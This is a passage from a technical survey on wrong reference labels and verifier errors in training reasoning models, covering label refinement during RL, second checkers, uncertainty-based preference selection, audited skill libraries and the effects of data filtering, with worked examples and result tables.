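The formula doesn't apply to systematic errors, because no number of unchecked pairs can replace a check that finds them. It also doesn't account for a shortage of tasks. A developer who has used every available problem can generate more attempts, but they will be graded against the same wrong reference answers.

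### Replacing wrong labels during training

Some methods try to repair labels without a reviewer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first separates two kinds of wrong label. An inactive wrong label is an answer the model never gives. Every attempt at the task gets a reward of 0, so the task wastes computation but teaches nothing false. An active wrong label is an answer the model gives, so training reinforces it.

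The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 competition maths problems, with eight attempts at each, and made 10% to 90% of the labels wrong. For inactive labels, they used strings the model was unlikely to produce. A wrong answer chosen in advance might not appear among the eight attempts, so for active labels they replaced the correct label during training with a wrong answer the model had just given.

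With half of the labels wrong, the model went through two phases. At first, its most common answer became right more often on correctly and wrongly labelled tasks alike. Accuracy on both groups rose to more than 60%. Later, accuracy kept improving on the correctly labelled tasks while the others fell behind. Yang and colleagues explain the early phase by the shared weights: what the model learns from correctly labelled problems also helps it solve the rest. They derive a critical share of wrong labels, below which the right answer gains on the wrong label during this phase:

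critical share = γG₁ ÷ (γG₁ + G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled tasks, and γ measures how strongly learning on the first group carries over to the second. If G₁ and G₂ are equal and γ is 0.5, the critical share is one third. A developer doesn't know γ in advance, so the formula is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting it.

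Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses the early phase to find better labels. It leaves all labels alone for the first five passes through the data. After that, it replaces a task's label with the model's current most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of attempts that give the most common answer has risen by more than 0.05 per pass, measured by the slope of a line fitted to all passes so far.
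- The current most common answer is also the one that has most often come first in earlier passes.

Suppose the stored answer to the second-largest-number question is wrongly 9, and the model's most common answer over six passes is 7, which it gives in 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of its eight attempts per pass. The share of attempts answering 7 rises with a slope of 0.079 per pass and the most common answer has stayed the same, so 7 replaces 9 and later correct attempts earn a reward.

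The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with replacement | Active: GRPO | Active: with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

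Replacement helped in every row, by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. On three tests outside mathematics, it helped by an average of 3.3 points with inactive labels and 4.6 with active ones. With 50% active labels, more than 90% of the replacement labels were right, and the method removed about 30% of the wrong labels. At 90% active labels, ordinary training made the model worse, and replacement only brought it back to its starting level.

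An older method for noisy labels did much worse. It keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that a model fits clean examples first. In GRPO, however, a loss near zero often means that all attempts at a task got the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. With 50% active labels, this method scored 18.1%, below the untrained model.

The size of Yang and colleagues' gain is uncertain. With active labels, their method scored higher at 50% wrong labels than at 30%, which suggests that results vary by several points from run to run. The gain also depends heavily on the threshold. At 50% active labels, a threshold of 0.05 gave 41.9%, while the other five gave 35.4% to 37.4% and plain GRPO gave 35.5%. A gradual trade-off between too many and too few replacements should produce a broader peak, so part of the 6.4-point gain may come from picking the best of several noisy results.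 On two 8-billion-parameter models, the maths gains were only 0.3 to 1.2 points, but on the original model, a larger set of 4,000 problems gave gains of 3.6 and 5.6 points.

The published rule may also stop working in long runs. A share can't rise above 100%, so a line fitted to the whole history becomes flatter as passes accumulate. After about 30 passes, no task can reach a slope of 0.05, and the rule returns every task to its original label.

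### When the majority answer is wrong

The rule can't distinguish growing skill from a growing misconception. If the model often fails to remove duplicates and the stored label is 9, training rewards that mistake. The answer 9 then becomes more common and more stable, so it meets both conditions and the wrong label stays. If the model learns the same mistake from other tasks, the rule could even replace a correct label with a wrong one. Sampling more attempts doesn't help, because a larger sample only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably.

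Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. This assumption fails for the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang studied, which were the model's own most common answers. It is also doubtful on hard tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. A developer who uses such a rule should audit the replaced labels and sample those from the hardest tasks separately.

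### Second opinions from another checker

A second checker can catch errors that the model and the first checker both miss. Suppose each of two checkers accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, their errors are independent, and the developer keeps only the attempts that both accept. Together they accept 81% of right attempts and 1% of wrong ones, so J is still 0.8. But filtered fine-tuning benefits greatly, because on tasks with a 5% success rate, the share of kept attempts that are wrong falls from 68% to 19%.

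Most of the benefit of a second checker disappears if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the second checker accepts half of the wrong attempts that the first one accepted, 54% of the accepted traces are still wrong. Language-model judges tend to make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

A checker that is more accurate on a fixed test won't necessarily make training much better. One specialised checker, xVerify, classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based matcher but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another team applied a rule first and then a model, which improved the trained model by 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejected answers, gave a similar gain with less overhead. In another study from the survey,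 judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while those at 92% or more improved it.

A checker that works differently from the model is more likely to make different mistakes. One system used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, to confirm the model's most common answer before rewarding it. In one comparison, this method averaged 35.40% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for training with true labels. But a proof only guarantees the answer to the formal version of the problem, so a question mistranslated into Lean can still produce a wrong label.

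The survey also reports that an unreliable checker can be useful for weighting votes. In one study, only 25–39% of the answers that a tool-based checker approved were right. Using its verdicts to weight the model's votes beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using them to discard answers made training worse. In another study, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

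### Selecting preference pairs by uncertainty

Other systems learn from preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) select pairs by how consistently a model judges them. In each round, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The system pairs high-ranked answers with low-ranked ones. A separate classifier, the estimator, then predicts whether each pair is in the right order.

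The estimator makes this prediction ten times, each time with random parts of its network switched off. If the ten predictions agree, the pair is more likely to enter training. If they conflict, the system gives it less weight. The measure is

uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Five predictions of 95% and five of 5% give a high uncertainty of 0.49. Ten predictions of 50% give zero, even though they favor neither answer, because the measure only detects disagreement among the predictions. It can also miss shared mistakes, since the estimator starts from the language model's own weights.

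On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, the model trained with the new method beat GPT-4's answers 13.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a model trained once on the original preferences. On two maths benchmarks, the gain was less than one point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the new method also added training pairs that the model had generated. Another language model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so that result also depends on the judge's preferences.

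### Skill libraries with an audit trail

*Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes stricter entry rules for an agent's library of stored procedures. The system turns successful traces into candidate skills, each with stated conditions for when it can be used and what it must produce. A separate checker replays each candidate on other tasks and under deliberate disturbances. If the skill passes, the system stores it with the test results, the tool outputs and the checker's version. The developer can later rerun the same tests to see whether the skill still works with a newer model.

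Each record includes hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the stored files. The agent can't edit the checker or the records. These measures protect against tampering, but not against errors made by a faulty checker. The evidence for the proposal is a small prototype on tasks with exact answers, which is much weaker than Tang and colleagues' experiments with tests designed to break a lesson. The two approaches could be combined, using those tests to choose what enters the library and the records to document why.

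### Do small clean sets beat large ones?

The idea that quality matters more than volume owes much to LIMO and s1, two 2025 projects that obtained strong reasoning from small sets of demonstrations. In their primer, Li and colleagues interpret these results as showing that a few demonstrations can bring out a skill the model already has, but they see little sign that a few can teach a new one. Such sets also tend to differ from larger ones in difficulty and style as well as correctness, so their success doesn't show that clean labels caused it.

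Several newer papers vary the filtering more directly. *HybridResearcher* (2026) used the same reinforcement learning recipe to train a research agent on either a selected set of tasks or the full pool of 21,000. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) fine-tuned command-line agents on either all of a stronger model's traces or only those that passed a checker. *Hint Tuning* (2026) made the same comparison for maths, training with and without traces that ended in a wrong answer.

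| Comparison | Selected set | Full set | Score, selected | Score, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HybridResearcher* | a fraction of the pool | 21,000 tasks | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 25,400 traces | 35,100 traces | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 3,500 traces | 7,100 traces | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| *Hint Tuning*, AIME 2025 | 421 traces | 1,000 traces | 43.3% | 50.0% |
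| *Hint Tuning*, HMMT 2025 | 421 traces | 1,000 traces | 33.3% | 53.3% |

The first result favours selection, but probably for reasons that have little to do with wrong labels. In the selected set, 71% of the groups contained both higher and lower rewards and so contributed to the update, compared with 38% in the full pool. Each training step therefore used nearly twice as many contributing groups. Mixed rewards can still be wrong, since an active wrong label also produces them.

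In the command-line experiments, the filter reduced the amount of training data used but did not clearly improve accuracy. The 2.2-point difference on the harder tasks is about as large as the reported spread of the individual scores.

In maths, by contrast, correct-only filtering lowered scores. It mainly removed long attempts at hard problems, and *Hint Tuning* argues that these contain useful habits such as splitting up a problem and checking intermediate results. But the full set was also more than twice as large. A comparison with 421 randomly chosen traces would show how much of the loss came from the filter and how much from having fewer examples. The two tests are also small, with 30 questions each, so the differences amount to two and six questions.

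In a related result, *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written reasoning ending in wrong answers sometimes taught a model more than correct solutions written by people. The paper suggests that models learn more easily from text close to what they would write themselves, even if some of its steps are wrong. The finding applies to imitation, where a trace with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound steps. In RLVR, a wrong label rewards the wrong answer itself, so these results don't contradict the damage Zhu and Kang found.

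The number of training tasks can matter little. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from training on only eight maths problems, before its reward levelled off after about 300 steps. At that point, a run with 2,048 problems did no better on the maths benchmarks. Because the comparison ends there, it is weaker evidence of what the larger set could achieve with more training. Llama models levelled off much sooner and needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on other tasks. The Qwen model may also have memorised much of MATH-500, as a larger model in the same family had.

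Variety can also make up for a smaller training set. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that under a fixed budget of 300 steps, small sets of mixed difficulty did better than large uniform ones. This result is again about the choice of tasks, as the labels were equally accurate.

Zhu and Kang's database experiment is the best test of the effect of clean labels alone. All five models did better with the corrected version of the same 600 examples. This shows that correcting labels helps when the number of examples stays the same, but not how many uncorrected examples would have the same effect. To find out, researchers would have to compare correcting labels with adding uncorrected examples, giving each the same total budget for generation, checking and training.

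### What filtering removes

Strict filters discard a lot of data. *BrowserForge* (2026) collected about 203,000 recordings of agents using websites and kept roughly 600,000 steps, only 30% of the total. Plenty of data can remain, but a filter that keeps only successes can't supply examples of tasks that nobody has solved. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), 768 correct traces already covered every problem the demonstrating model could solve without help, so the researchers had to add hints to failed attempts to get examples of the others.

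Removing every mistake also removes examples of recovery. Li and colleagues warn that cleaned agent traces often leave out the failed actions and retries that show which decisions mattered. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents, therefore keeps a small share of traces with mistakes, provided the agent recovers and reaches an acceptable answer. It rejects traces in which more than half of the code fails, and it doesn't train the model to imitate the steps that went wrong.

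Checking solutions for correctness also doesn't remove useless steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also trained models on valid solutions that calculated every quantity in a problem, whether or not the answer depended on it. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of the models' solutions were free of unnecessary calculations, compared with 99.9% after training on minimal solutions. When 10% of the training solutions were minimal, the share rose to about three quarters. A small number of well-chosen examples can therefore change a model's behavior, and developers don't have to discard the rest.

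The drift towards easy tasks follows from the arithmetic of filtering. Suppose half of the attempts are at easy tasks with a 90% success rate and half are at hard tasks with a 10% success rate. A checker that accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones produces this training set:

| Tasks | Share of accepted traces | Wrong share of those traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82% | 1% |
| Hard | 18% | 50% |
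| All | 100% | 10% |

A developer can restore the balance by keeping equal numbers of traces from easy and hard tasks, but the share of wrong traces in the whole set then rises from 10% to about 26%. Checking only the accepted traces from hard tasks avoids much of this conflict between balance and accuracy, because they make up 18% of the accepted traces but contain 90% of the errors.
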